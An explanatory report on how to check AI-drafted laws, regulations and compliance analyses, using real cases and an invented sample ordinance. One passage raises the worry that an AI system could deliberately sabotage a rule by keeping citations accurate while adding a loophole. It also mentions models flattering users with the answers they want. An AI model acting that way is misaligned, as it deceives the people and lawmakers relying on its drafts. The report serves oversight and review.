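# Checking laws, regulations and compliance analyses drafted by AI

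## What AI-drafted legal text is and what it means to check it

AI-drafted legal text is wording for a law, regulation or legal assessment written wholly or largely by a language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT that generates text in response to a request. Current systems can produce almost any legal document on demand, including constitutions, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out. Some of these drafts end up binding people. Checking a draft means finding out, before it binds anyone, whether it is legally sound and does what its sponsors want. Lawyers developed most of the checks for drafts by other lawyers. Drafts by a language model differ in which faults they contain and how hard those faults are to notice in the prose.

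### The kinds of legal text

A bill is a proposed law that a member puts before a legislature. Members seldom write the text themselves. Legislative counsel, the lawyers a legislature or government employs to turn policy into bill text, often write it for them. The US House of Representatives has an office of these lawyers. A bill becomes a statute if the legislature passes it and, where the constitution requires a signature, the president or governor signs it.

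A regulation is a rule that an executive agency writes to fill in a statute. In the United States, regulations "generally start with an act of Congress", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013). The higher law that gives a body the power to make rules, and limits that power, is its enabling law. Ohio State University uses the Clean Water Act as an example. Congress set the basic structure for keeping pollution out of water, and under that law the Environmental Protection Agency writes the wastewater standards and runs the permit programs. An agency must publish its proposal and take public comments, and GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* also lists internal and interagency reviews. Congress does not have to vote on the final wording. The regulation can still carry the force of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of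 Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

An ordinance is a law that a city or county council passes. A council member, the city's lawyers or a department may draft it. Like an agency, the council needs an enabling law, usually a state or national one.

A compliance analysis assesses whether given facts, products or conduct satisfy given legal requirements. Unlike a statute or regulation, it does not make law. A company's lawyers or an outside consultant typically write it, and a manager or an official relies on it. The most serious error is a false clearance, a finding that a requirement is met when it is not. The same AI tool may draft several kinds of legal text. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes a commercial tool that drafts compliance guidance as well as proposed statutes and regulations, and that Virginia's then governor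 ordered all state agencies to use.

These texts are ranked, and when a lower one contradicts a higher one, the higher one prevails. A constitution ranks above statutes, and statutes rank above regulations. In a federal country, national law generally prevails over state law where both apply, and ordinances rank below both. A court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the issuing body's enabling law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch* describes agencies' rulemaking as valid only within the area that a statute delegates, and subject to the courts. A reviewer therefore has to check a regulation or an ordinance against the higher law.

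### Why fluent wording proves little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they expose a network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's connections whenever the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they reward outputs that people prefer or that pass automatic tests. The result is a program that produces text resembling the text it learned from. It does not look anything up unless someone connects it to a search tool. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this yields perfect spelling but unreliable facts. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, whereas a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts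 that a model fresh from pre-training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training does not reliably fix this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. Legal drafting contains both kinds of content, since stock phrases recur in thousands of statutes but the number of the article that governs a particular matter looks much more like a birthday.

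In one test on legal questions, how directly an AI model's answer addressed the question was almost unrelated to how accurate its facts were. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models without web access. For the 737 questions that called for a written answer, automated graders scored directness and, separately, how well the facts matched an expert's reference answer. The correlation between the two scores was 0.08 over 11,055 answers. The hardest written questions mostly asked for one exact fact, such as which magistrate wrote a ruling or which article of a 2022 statute sets out a conciliator's duties. Because the models worked from memory and newer ones have since appeared, the absolute scores are a poor guide to how a current model with a legal database would perform, but the weak link between directness and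 accuracy may well persist.

An older experiment shows the same gap in a document with a formal structure. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on Poland's 2025 exam for adjudicators of public procurement disputes, which includes writing a judgment. The official jury gave two of the three judgments 7 out of 10 for language, but gave all three zero for their use of legal provisions. Jury members admitted that the texts had looked valid to them too at first glance.

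Contract clauses are closer to legislation than exam answers are, because the parties are bound by the words. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) collected nearly 8,900 clauses from four small, cheap models and graded them with a panel of three models, one of which had also written some of the clauses. People reviewed about a tenth of the results. About 59% of the clauses fell at levels 3 and 4 of a five-level risk scale, meaning that they looked usable but still needed legal review or redrafting. The models did best on form and structure, and worse on regulatory compliance and the division of risk. One clause capped a provider's liability at the fees paid but made no exception for fraud. The wording of such a clause looks fine because the fault is an omission. Clean prose is at least a hint that a human drafter took trouble over the text, but a language model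 produces it without effort.

### What counts as a check

In the rest of this report, a check consists of a standard, a procedure and an error rate. The standard is something outside the draft to compare it with, such as the official text of a statute or a set of worked cases with known answers. The procedure is a series of steps definite enough for a second person to repeat. The error rate is how often the procedure passes a faulty text and how often it rejects a sound one. A senior colleague who reads the draft and thinks it looks fine may be right, but that reading is not a check in this sense because it lacks all three parts.

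People leave out the error rate. "We know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems," the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), and that includes how likely they are to err. The Polish exam shows how this omission can mislead. Karp's team also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the three judgments. It had a procedure, and its standard was the official marking criteria together with a correct legal analysis. GPT-4o gave 88 points out of 100 to a judgment that the jury had marked at 37, and 85 to one that the jury had marked at 8. It gave every judgment 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, while the jury gave them all zero. Without the jury's marks for comparison, an official could have taken the 88 at face value.

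Manrique and colleagues measured the error rate of their checker, GPT-5.4, which flagged answers that contained a wrong or invented citation. A legal team then looked up each cited provision. The model and the team agreed in 91% of cases. The model raised no false alarms in the sample, so all the disagreements were bad citations it had missed. A reviewer can therefore act on a flag at once but should still check the citations in answers the model passes.

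The same grader did much worse at judging whether an answer would be useful to a practising lawyer. It approved 8.8% of the answers, while the humans approved 41.8%. A grader's error rate therefore applies only to the question it was measured on, and a good record on citations is no reason to trust it on anything else. Graders can also err in either direction, since this one was too harsh and the Polish one was far too lenient.

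Agreement among models is a weak standard for checking an answer, because models tend to share their mistakes. On the multiple-choice part of the Colombian test, a majority vote among all 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Three classes of question

A reviewer can answer some questions by looking up the sources. These include whether an authority (a statute, regulation, court decision or other source that a legal text relies on) exists, and whether a quotation matches the original. Looking these up exposes fabricated citations, which are references to sources or quotations that do not exist. A clerk or a simple program with access to the official texts can do this with very few errors.

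Usually the problem is that nobody checks the source. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that has counted AI hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Making the source available in one click does not solve this. *AI-Voyager* (2026) presents a system in which members of the public question and redraft rules on AI, and can open the passage behind any answer. In a study with 24 participants, the citations reassured people that an answer had a basis but rarely led them to check it. A procedure for this kind of question therefore has to name the person who opens the source, or the program that fetches and compares it.

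Other questions need expert judgement, such as whether the draft conflicts with other law or whether a cited provision supports the claim based on it. There are texts to read for these questions too, but someone has to interpret them. Among 5,140 citations in the Colombian answers, 1.6% pointed to law that did not exist, and 45.2% pointed to real law that did not support the claim. A reviewer who checked only whether the cited law existed, which is a question of the first class, would have caught about one faulty citation in thirty.

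Experts also make errors, though their error rates are harder to see. Narayanan and Singh concede that lawyers may reasonably disagree about whether a clause is enforceable. Where there is no agreed answer, the closest available measure of error is how often reviewers working separately reach different results. Experts are also poor proofreaders. In a multi-stage expert review of the Colombian test questions, reviewers edited 93% of the approved items, yet one answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)". A program that compares number words with numerals would have caught that. It makes little sense to have lawyers look for errors a program can catch when there are questions that need their legal judgment.

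In the last class, a reviewer can find faults but cannot show that none remain. This class includes loopholes, which are ways to obey the words of a law while defeating its purpose. One worked example proves that a loophole exists, but a failed search shows only that the reviewers did not find one in the time they had. The people bound by the law will have years to look, and money at stake. Ambiguity is similar. Wording is ambiguous if competent readers can apply it to the same facts with different results, so two readers who disagree are enough to establish ambiguity, but even twenty who agree cannot rule it out. The effects of a law are less certain still, since they depend on how people and courts respond. A drafting office could measure how well its reviewers find loopholes by planting known ones in a text and counting how many they find, but the success rate would apply only to the kinds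 of loophole someone thought to plant.

Results from the three classes should not go into an average. Narayanan and Singh score each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or certain to cause litigation) on nine dimensions, and the clause's final grade is its worst score:

$$R(x) = \max_{d} \, s_d(x)$$

where $s_d(x)$ is the severity of clause $x$ on dimension $d$. Eight scores of 1 and a single 5 average out at about 1.4, which looks excellent. The rule gives that clause a 5. Laws call for the same treatment, because clear definitions do not rescue an ordinance that the council had no power to pass.

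### Using AI to draft the rules for AI

Checking matters to people who hope to give AI systems some of the work of governing AI, including drafting safety rules. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *AI for AI safety* that AI labour is likely to speed up AI development, and that safety work will probably fall behind if it cannot use the same labour. Most of the essay is about technical research, but it also lists helping to design and implement policy on export controls and domestic regulation as a use for AI labour.

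Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, expects that institutions designed by AI will likely one day outperform those designed by people, and uses the administrative agency as a model for delegating governance to AI. Legislatures already give power to agencies that know more than they do and that may drift from their purpose. Administrative law deals with this partly by requiring the legislature to give a guiding principle and the agency to give its true reasons and hear the public. Some decisions may have to stay with humans, or at least under close human direction; Caputo suggests critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. In one example, an AI system researches and proposes the threshold at which a developer must run a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person may still have to accept or reject the proposal.

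That person needs some way to tell a good threshold from a bad one. Caputo relies on process, since courts can verify that an agency gave reasons and considered the evidence even when they cannot judge the outcome. The analogy is weakest here, because a language model can write plausible reasons as easily as plausible clauses. Caputo recognizes this problem and looks to techniques for inspecting a model's internals and monitoring its reasoning, which might show whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

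There is also an objection of principle. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems, which would be subject to the law, could in effect write their own law without any legitimate claim to do so. The first steps toward this have already been taken. Costa Rican legislators had ChatGPT write a bill to regulate AI and submitted the output unchanged, according to DailyAI. In an experiment described in *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents drafted a constitution for themselves that included rules on their replication and self-modification.

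Carlsmith counts deliberate sabotage by AI systems among the most serious worries about the approach. Honest mistakes are scattered throughout a draft, and many will show up when someone checks it against a record. A system trying to make a rule fail would do better to keep the citations correct and add a loophole.

### The sample ordinance

In 2023, Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had drafted. Suppose a city council asked a language model for a short law on the same subject and received the text below. This ordinance and the Act it names are invented. Each check from here on uses the ordinance as its worked example.

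> **Sample ordinance (invented)**
>
> (1) "Meter" means a Department water meter installed at a dwelling.
>
> (2) The Department shall replace a stolen meter free of charge within 30 days after the customer reports the theft.
>
> (3) If the Department misses the deadline in section 4, the customer owes no water charges until the meter is replaced.
>
> (4) Section 2 does not apply to a customer who failed to take reasonable care of the meter.
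>
> (5) This ordinance is made under article 61 of the State Water Services Act.

The "Department" is the city's water department. The State Water Services Act has 48 articles, and article 30 lets only the state regulator waive water charges.

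## Governments that draft with AI, and laws whose AI authorship was hidden

Before reading a draft closely, a reviewer should find out whether a person or a language model wrote it, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Often nobody discloses this. In Porto Alegre, 35 council members voted for the water-meter ordinance without knowing that a chatbot had written it for their colleague.

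### The Porto Alegre ordinance

After months of complaints from residents who had to pay to replace stolen water meters, Councillor Ramiro Rosário turned to ChatGPT in June 2023. According to the South China Morning Post, his prompt asked only for a municipal law, originating in the council and not the executive, that would stop the water department from charging owners for the new meters. The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, which retells reporting by The Washington Post, says the response took about 15 seconds. ChatGPT returned eight provisions and a written justification. The draft included two ideas that had never occurred to Rosário, which he liked and kept: a 30-day deadline for replacing a stolen meter, and a penalty under which the owner would owe nothing on the water bill if the city missed that deadline.

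Lawyers and committees reviewed the text without discovering that ChatGPT had written it. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT*, the first version broke off early because ChatGPT had reached a character limit. Rosário had not noticed, but the council's drafting section did, and he went back to ChatGPT for more. The section also put the wording into the usual legislative style, but it changed little else and did not object to the content. Several committees then examined the bill, and the council passed it unanimously in October.

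The ordinance took effect on 23 November, and Rosário revealed six days later that AI had written it. He told Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, that the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote" if he had revealed this earlier. He also wanted to start a public debate about AI. According to To Vima, the law was purposely boring and Rosário calculated that it would pass easily. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how an AI draft would fare on a contested subject.

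Some of Rosário's colleagues were fascinated and others complained about the secrecy. Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, first called the ordinance a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws would follow. By the next day he had changed his mind, saying that AI drafting was going to be a trend anyway. He may be right about the trend, but that doesn't address his worry about more complex laws.

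Rosário argued in his defence that councillors routinely copy a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does the same from a database of laws. For a reviewer, the comparison fails because a model working from memory does not consult any particular law, so there may be no original to find. When a councillor copies an ordinance, the reviewer can find the original and ask the other city whether 30 days was long enough.

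### "Claude responded:"

In June 2026 text from a chatbot appeared by accident in the records of the US Congress. The Advocate reports that a Washington Post reporter posted a screenshot of the summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment came from the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. The summary began with a sentence fragment, a time of day and the words "Claude responded:". Someone had copied an answer from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and pasted it in without removing the label.

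Luna's explanation changed. According to Engadget's *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling*, she first posted that her staff had used AI to correct a draft, and that this was no shock because most staff use it. She deleted the posts and then wrote that her staff had only checked the spelling and grammar of the summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026) records that she also said no legislation is ever drafted with AI. The stray label is good evidence that Claude produced text for the summary, but it is no evidence either way about the amendment. If the staffer had deleted that one line, there would have been no visible trace of AI use.

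Luna's office had not broken the House's rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which carries the Post's later investigation, lists what current House guidance forbids staff to do with a chatbot: enter sensitive material such as constituents' details, generate deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. Staff may therefore use a chatbot to draft a bill, but not to finalize it. An aide in another office said that he writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. In theory, a staffer who breaks the rules risks penalties ranging from loss of access to the tools to prison. Nobody the reporters asked could name a case of formal discipline, and most staffers said they did not know the rules.

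Requiring a human to take the last step is also a weak safeguard, because the rule does not specify what that person should compare the text with. A staffer who skims the draft and presses "submit" has arguably complied. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has a stricter policy. Staff must take AI training and may not use AI to generate final products such as floor speeches, and the office holds unannounced spot checks.

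Figures on how many legislative staff use AI usually trace back to the National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents US state legislatures. *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter about technology in legislatures, reports that the share of staff using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, citing the conference's 2025 survey. Pluribus News (2025) gives the same figures and adds that most states have no official policy on staff use of generative AI. The conference's slides on a 2024 survey give the number of states instead of the share of staff. Staff from at least 8 states were using AI tools, and staff from at least 20 were considering it. A count of states can't be converted into a share of staff, so the size of the jump is somewhat uncertain. The 44% is also the share of staff using AI for any legislative work, not the share of bills drafted by AI.

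### The US Department of Transportation

The Department of Transportation writes the federal rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staffers, that the department planned to draft such rules with Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. The presenter told them that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a rule it wants to make. One staffer recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

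That omission makes the 80% to 90% hard to interpret. Much of a rulemaking document is preamble, where the agency gives its reasons, and a model can write that part quickly. The presenter reportedly described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". But a bad preamble can lead a court to set aside a good rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, a court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that this includes a rule whose agency overlooked an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence.

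The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set targets of at most 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini and 30 days to take a rule from idea to a draft ready for White House review. That would leave almost the whole month for checking, but Zerzan also wanted volume. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes, and "We're flooding the zone." The department's workforce of 57,000 had shrunk by nearly 4,000 since the start of Trump's second term, including a loss of more than 100 attorneys. With more drafts and fewer lawyers, each draft gets less attention. The presenter was not much concerned about invented content because staff would deal with it, and one employee took this to mean that the job would become proofreading.

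By the time of ProPublica's report, the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished at the time. Its official documents since then put more weight on quality than Zerzan did. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) restored procedures for writing and clearing rules, and argued that better rules would outweigh any small delay. A department AI policy dated 26 August (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. The policy carries the Secretary's signature, but its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026", a placeholder that a person could also have left but that a search for "XX" would have found.

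The department also uses AI to sort public comments on proposed rules and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Former federal officials warn in the same piece that courts may overturn rules made with such help, because an agency must show reasoned decision-making and usually cannot explain how its AI system reached a conclusion.

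### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has a larger plan. When the government announced its Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025, it claimed AI would cut the time needed to make a law by up to 70%. A white paper followed in January 2026. The cabinet's general secretariat wrote it with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). PwC is also providing its own legal and AI services for the project, so at least one co-author has a commercial interest in it.

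The centrepiece is a "digital twin" of the law, a single machine-readable collection of all the country's legislation, regulations and case law. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* describes how officials could ask how a proposed law would interact with existing ones, and the system would look for gaps, conflicts and redundancies. The system would also draft new legislation within limits that people set, then track the law's effects against chosen measures. A complete, current collection would help reviewers even if AI drafted nothing, because they could check drafts against it.

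The white paper ranks legislative coherence and clarity above "faster law", which is in some tension with the 70% figure. It also promises that people will make the decision at every critical point. The strength of that safeguard depends on how many critical points there are and what the official sees at each one. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects the government to add audit trails, kill switches and ethics reviews. The government's announcement gives no figures for time saved, laws drafted or errors caught, so the 70% is still a forecast.

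### When checking costs more than drafting

The best argument for drafting with AI is that many lawmakers and agencies are short of help. Senators in South Dakota have no full-time staff, and one, Amber Hulse, uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and legislation. People familiar with House operations told the Post that Congress cannot oversee an executive branch that works much faster than it does. Ascher (2026) argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies in the next administration may have a lot to do and fewer people to do it. A model can also review the legal literature, set out competing views and raise objections to a proposal before opponents do. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a paper for the advocacy group Public Citizen, opposes AI in rulemaking but reports its supporters' claim that AI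 could weigh more variables and assumptions in an impact assessment than people can.

Critics reply that a fast draft saves nothing if someone has to redo the work to find out whether it is right. Ascher proposes that agencies not use a model's output where verifying it would take about as much effort as doing the analysis, or more. A lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule fits the holding of one case, but checking that the rule is consistent with every relevant precedent is much harder because the lawyer has to search for cases the model missed.

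Skerry thinks the evidence behind a rule fails this test. Staff would have to verify each item the model relied on and search for what it had left out, which would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. She may be right about the search for omissions, since it means repeating the original research. Verifying the items the model used looks much quicker. It is therefore more useful to assess each task separately than to give one answer for all of rulemaking, and an agency can measure some of the time involved. Ascher suggests running a model on the public comments from a past rulemaking and comparing its summary with the agency's own. If staff also timed the work, they would learn what the model missed and whether it saved time.

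Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared drafting rules with Gemini to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". Offices can use interns' work when someone who knows the subject reads it, but many of the department's staff with that knowledge have left.

### What disclosure gives a reviewer

Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator who used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI, wants a watermark on AI-generated work and doesn't object to AI-written bills "as long as it's clear". Such a label is a start, but it doesn't distinguish a bill that a model wrote from one that a model spell-checked, and it will appear on most drafts as more offices use AI.

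A reviewer needs to know in detail how an agency used AI. *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* (Ascher, July 2025) describes a public comment in which Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, asked a federal agency how it had used AI in a proposed rule. The organization asked about the product and its training data, the prompts, the outputs, and how staff used and validated those outputs.

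The prompt is probably the most useful item, because it lets the reviewer separate what the sponsor wanted from what the model added. Suppose the council member behind the sample ordinance asked only for a law making the Department replace stolen meters free of charge. Then the model added the 30-day deadline in section 2, the waiver of water charges in section 3 and the exception for careless customers in section 4. The waiver is the first fault the reviewer can report, because it costs the city money and nobody asked for it. It may still be a good idea, as Rosário thought his was, but someone with authority has to decide that. Without the prompt, the reviewer can't tell that the sponsor never asked for the waiver.

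Reviewers can also check the prompts for leading questions. Models tend to give users the answers they want, so "explain why this rule is lawful" and "is this rule lawful?" may get different answers. Ascher recommends that reviewers see the prompts for this reason. A reviewer who has the prompt and the name of the model can also run the request again. If a deadline in the draft comes out as 30 days once and 60 the next time, the number probably had no basis. Getting 30 every time would be weaker evidence that it had one, since a model can repeat the same guess.

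All this depends on somebody keeping the prompts. Under the Department of Transportation's August policy, its systems delete prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first archive anything that counts as an official record, so some prompts will survive. But under Zerzan's timetable the White House would receive a draft on day 30, about three weeks after the systems had deleted any unarchived prompt from the first day. Changing the default would be easy, because a prompt is a few lines of text that an office could file with the draft.

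US law may already require some disclosure. Courts have long read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule and to explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they use. Ascher thinks it is unclear whether this covers every use of AI, though an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment arguing that it does. Skerry describes a lawsuit that a student advocacy group brought in October 2025 to make the government disclose how much it uses AI in rulemaking. Federal agencies also have to publish inventories of their AI uses, but these cover tools and purposes, so they are of limited help in checking a particular rule.

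Rosário objected that disclosure would have led colleagues to reject a good law because AI wrote it. That could well happen. A council could reduce the risk by having sponsors give the prompt to the drafting section and the committees, whose job is to examine the text, some time before the vote. But disclosure relies on sponsors being honest, so a reviewer who hears nothing about AI should not conclude that a person wrote the draft. It is safer to run the same checks on every draft and use disclosure to decide where to look most closely.

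### Detecting AI text

Software that guesses whether a model wrote a text looks like a way around dishonest drafters. Some detectors are classifiers trained on samples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable the words are to a language model. A common measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word $w_i$ based on the words before it. If the model predicts most words correctly, perplexity is low, and the detector treats that as a sign of machine writing. This method is poorly suited to legal drafting because human drafters reuse stock phrases on purpose and copy from other laws, so their work is predictable too. Editing makes detection even harder. Porto Alegre's drafting section put ChatGPT's text into the council's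 usual style, as it presumably does with all drafts.

False alarms matter most when few drafts are AI-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bills are AI-drafted, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It flags 90 AI-drafted bills and 45 human-written ones, so a third of its flags are false. If stock legal phrasing raises the false-alarm rate to 20%, it wrongly flags 180 human-written bills, and two thirds of its flags are false. A legislature can't work out which rate applies to its own bills from an error rate that a vendor measured on student essays.

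A drafting office can measure a detector's error rates on its own bills. To count false alarms, it can run the detector on a few hundred bills from before 2020, when language models were not writing legislation, and treat every flag as an error. The resulting rate may be somewhat too high, because old statutes are often in a model's training data, which makes them especially predictable to the model. To count misses, the office can generate bills with current models, have its editors put them into house style, and see how many the detector fails to flag. Even a very accurate detector would show only that a model had probably produced the words, not what the prompt was or whether anyone had checked the result.

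The same error rates decide how far to trust an estimate of the AI-written share of all bills. The share of bills that a detector flags is not the answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. The standard correction is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated true share, $q$ the share flagged, $s$ the share of AI-written bills that the detector catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Take a detector that flags 15% of a year's bills and catches 90% of the AI-written ones. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimate is about 12%. With a rate of 12%, it drops to about 4%. Anyone reading such an estimate should look first for the false-alarm rate, and then for whether the researchers measured it on legislation.

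## What reviewers of human-drafted bills catch and miss

Legislatures had ways of catching mistakes in bills long before AI drafting. In Australia, for example, several trained people usually read a government bill before it reaches parliament, so human drafting is a fairly demanding baseline for AI. Serious mistakes still get through, including two in major US laws that took years to repair.

### From instructions to a finished bill

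The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the Australian government's bills. It generally starts a project only after the agency that wants the law sends written instructions. OPC (2026) asks the agency to have a senior official clear the instructions and to point out anything that is incomplete or may change. Two drafters usually work on the text, in a team under a senior drafter. A small, simple regulation can take three to eight weeks, and a complex one is likely to take six to eighteen months.

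The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), written for the office's clients in the US Congress, lists the main questions drafters ask: whom the policy applies to, who will carry it out, what happens if people disobey, when it starts, and whether existing law has to change to make room for it. On the first question, the office asks whether a policy for "the States" also covers the territories and the District of Columbia.

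OPC's drafters write their questions into the draft, in italics and square brackets below the provision. They also bracket any wording they are not yet sure of, so the agency can see which words are firm. In a language model's draft, every word normally looks equally settled. Someone could ask the model to bracket doubtful wording, but they would have to test whether it bracketed the right words.

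OPC prefers agencies to comment on a draft rather than rewrite it. *Drafting process*, a guide from the Department of the Premier and Cabinet in the Australian state of Queensland, gives similar advice. If a provision does not work, the agency's official should explain the problem and give an example, because a rewritten provision without an explanation is far less useful to the drafter. The official should also test the draft against scenarios and confirm that Cabinet authorised everything in it. The Queensland guide's rule that drafters treat silence about a provision as approval looks risky, because an official who skims the draft approves most of it without reading it carefully.

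The scenario test exposes a fault in section 1 of the sample ordinance. A bakery owner who reported a stolen meter would get no free replacement, because the ordinance covers only meters "installed at a dwelling". A drafter would ask the sponsor whether the council meant to leave out businesses. The sponsor might well say yes, since households can least afford a new meter. But if the prompt asked only for free replacement of stolen meters, the model added this limit, as it did the waiver in section 3.

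In Queensland, a second drafter, usually a more senior one, reviews a bill when the draft is nearly final. A fresh reader can catch gaps that the original drafter can easily miss because they know what the text is supposed to mean. *Editorial services*, from Australia's national Office of Parliamentary Counsel, describes how editors there check every cross-reference, read amendments into the existing law to see whether they work, and look for other pending changes to the same provisions. The minister still has to approve the text. If a bill amends a law that belongs to another minister, that minister has to approve the amendments too, according to the *Legislation Handbook* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. US federal agencies do a similar review when Congress asks them to look at a draft, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States.

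These procedures are specific, and most compare the draft with something outside it. The OPC and Queensland guides don't give error rates for any step, so it is hard to say how much skipping one raises the risk of errors.

### The workload of the US House office

The US House office does this work for any member who asks. It must stay impartial on policy and keep an attorney-client relationship with members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*. Members are not required to have the office prepare their bills, according to an older Congressional Research Service guide, so a member can introduce a chatbot's draft that no attorney there has read.

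Warren Burke, who heads the office, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the office had prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024 (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). Members introduced 10,564 bills, so the office prepared almost three for each one introduced. It had 68 attorneys in the second year, or about one for every 380 documents prepared per year. Each attorney therefore averaged more than one document a day, although many amendments are presumably short.

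The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. New hires also take time away from drafting at first, because the attorneys who know an area of law best have to train them in it.

Burke also reported that requests in the first 60 days of a Congress had risen by 72%. The increase did not last, which is a reason to doubt that AI caused it. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* compares that figure with Burke's testimony from March 2026, which covers 13 months. The last row of this table covers those 13 months minus the first 60 days.

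| Requests to the House office | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |
| First 13 months without the first 60 days | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |

The whole increase came in the first 60 days, and requests were then slightly fewer than in the previous Congress. Because the number of requests has barely grown, if AI is adding to the office's work, it is probably making each request harder to handle.

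To save time, the office set up a "formatting only" track for clients who already have a text and want it put into the proper format without legal review. Burke reasons that not every client wants a review, and that attorneys can then concentrate on those who do. That makes sense for a bill that a member introduces to make a point and does not expect to pass. But once formatted, an unreviewed draft looks like a reviewed one, so a committee that later takes up such a bill should ask which track it went through, especially if a model wrote it.

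### What the office's staff and advisers say about AI drafts

In an August 2026 Politico article by Owen Dahlkamp, eight current and former officials who have worked with the office described congressional staff and outside groups sending in bills they had drafted with Claude or ChatGPT.

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI misses the differences between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax bill by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction lowers their taxable income by that amount, which saves them $220 at a 22% tax rate. An exclusion keeps money out of taxable income, and a grant is a payment that can go to people who owe no tax. A sponsor who asks a chatbot to "give families $1,000 for childcare" leaves the choice among these to the model.

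In another example, a bill that defines "State" as the 50 states can shut Washington, D.C. and tribal nations out of a federal program. The House office's guide distinguishes between "means" and "includes" in such definitions. If "State" *means* the 50 states, the list is complete, but if it *includes* them, other places may count too. The definition reads well either way, and an attorney catches the problem by asking who should get the money. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, named incorrect references to statutes as another problem and compared them to software bugs.

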